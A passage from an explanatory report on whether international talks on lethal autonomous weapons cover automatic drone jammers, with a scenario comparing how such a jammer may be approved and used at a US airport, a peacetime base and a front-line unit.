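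Countries disagreed about what to do next. Austria regretted that a few delegations had secured deletions and major changes at the last minute, and wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists quoted by the Associated Press blamed both Russia and the United States for the weaker language.

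### Do the drafts cover jamming?

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, does not mention jamming or electronic attack. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a particular use only damages objects. An automatic jammer can identify, select and, in a loose sense, engage a drone, but the draft does not make clear whether a jammer is a weapon.

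The group's later clarification of its definition slightly strengthens the case for including jammers. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair recorded the understanding, just before the report's adoption, that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the definition by calling its product defensive. But capability matters only if the product includes a weapon, so it is still unclear whether the definition covers jammers.

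The chair also explained that personnel can keep a system outside the definition by choosing a specific group of targets in advance, such as one particular formation, but not by approving a category within which the system finds its own targets. For a jammer, approving "the three drones approaching from the north" would be a choice of specific targets, while approving "any drone on this list of models until midnight" would approve a category and leave the selection to the software. Pressing Kvertus's single button could be either kind of approval.

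Even a text that clearly included jammers might do little to restrict them. The December draft prohibits systems whose "effects in attack" users cannot anticipate and limit. Under the law of war an attack is an act of violence, and many lawyers doubt that interfering with a radio signal is violent in itself. That doubt is weaker when jamming predictably makes an aircraft fall on people. The convention also concerns armed conflict, so it would not cover a police unit at a peacetime airport.

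The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked the experts to restore a limit, dropped from the draft, that would allow autonomous weapons to engage only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. The ICRC is concerned that an object that is military only because of its present use may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A purpose-built attack drone would meet the requirement, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade might not, because it is military only through its use. If the limit applied to jammers, it could forbid automatic jamming of some of the drones that soldiers most want to stop. The limit makes sense for missiles but seems a poor fit for jamming, where a mistake about a quadcopter rarely kills anyone.

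Other parts of the December draft would suit jammers better. They call for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the system in time. These resemble the zones, periods and automatic time limits that planners of counter-drone systems could set anyway. Türkiye has recorded its understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, and does not require constant direct control.

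### An airport, a base and a front line

Suppose the same jammer, with the same software and automatic mode, is deployed at an American airport, at a US military base in peacetime, and with an American unit fighting abroad.

| | Airport police unit | Military base in peacetime | Front-line unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may jam | Certified officers with approved equipment | Personnel the Defense Department has authorised, at a covered site | Soldiers acting under orders and the law of war |
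| What others settle first | Training, equipment approval, FAA safety review | Site's legal status, legal review, FAA safety review | Rules of engagement, frequencies to protect |
| Who approves a use | An officer who judges the threat credible | The commander or a delegated officer | The commander, often for a zone and period |
| May a machine start it? | No specific rule, and hard to justify | Yes, under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, under Directive 3000.09 |

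At the airport, a radar finds a drone 2 kilometres from the jammer, flying towards it at 15 metres per second. The police want to start jamming before it is 1 kilometre away, which gives them 67 seconds. The force must already have its certification and equipment, and the FAA should already have assessed the jammer's effect on the approach path. An officer checks that the drone is not an authorised inspection flight, decides that the threat is credible and asks the control tower whether jamming would put an aircraft at risk. If nobody at the tower answers for four minutes, about as long as it took to reach the military in the New Mexico case, the drone will have flown 3.6 kilometres. The police and the tower therefore need a direct line and an agreed rule for when it fails, and near an approach path the safer rule is to leave the jammer off.

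Section 124n gives its powers to people, and neither it nor the conditions that Fox Rothschild lists for local police mention software. An officer who switched on the automatic mode could hardly have judged that a drone nobody had yet detected was a credible threat, although a police chief could argue that the officer had already made the decision by switching it on. At an airport with 200 harmless tracks a day, software that wrongly jammed 1 per cent of them would do so twice a day on average.

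The base commander has to know that section 130i covers the site, that lawyers have reviewed the system and that the FAA has assessed it. The commander can then delegate approval to a duty officer. A supervised automatic mode is easier to justify at the base than at the airport, because Directive 3000.09 allows it and it probably doesn't need the senior review. The commander still has to consider interference when choosing the sector and hours, since the base may be only a few kilometres from a civilian airfield. In peacetime most unknown drones near the base are likely to be harmless, as at the airport, so legal permission is a weak reason to leave the automatic mode on all day.

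The front-line unit does not have to consult the FAA, and section 130i does not apply outside the United States. Its commander acts under rules of engagement, and electronic warfare staff at a higher headquarters list the frequencies that jammers must avoid. An FPV drone can cross the last 300 metres in less time than people needed to classify one object in the radar-screen experiment, so approval has to cover a zone and a period. The commander might allow automatic jamming for two hours and order a pause when the unit's own drones return. An allied army would follow its own national policy, which may be stricter or looser than the American directive.

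If the unit brought its jammer home and lent it to the airport, most of these approvals would not apply there. The police officers would need their own training, and the FAA would have to assess the new site. The exemption from the Pentagon's senior review would not allow the police to use the automatic mode, and engineers might have to disable that mode before the jammer left the base.
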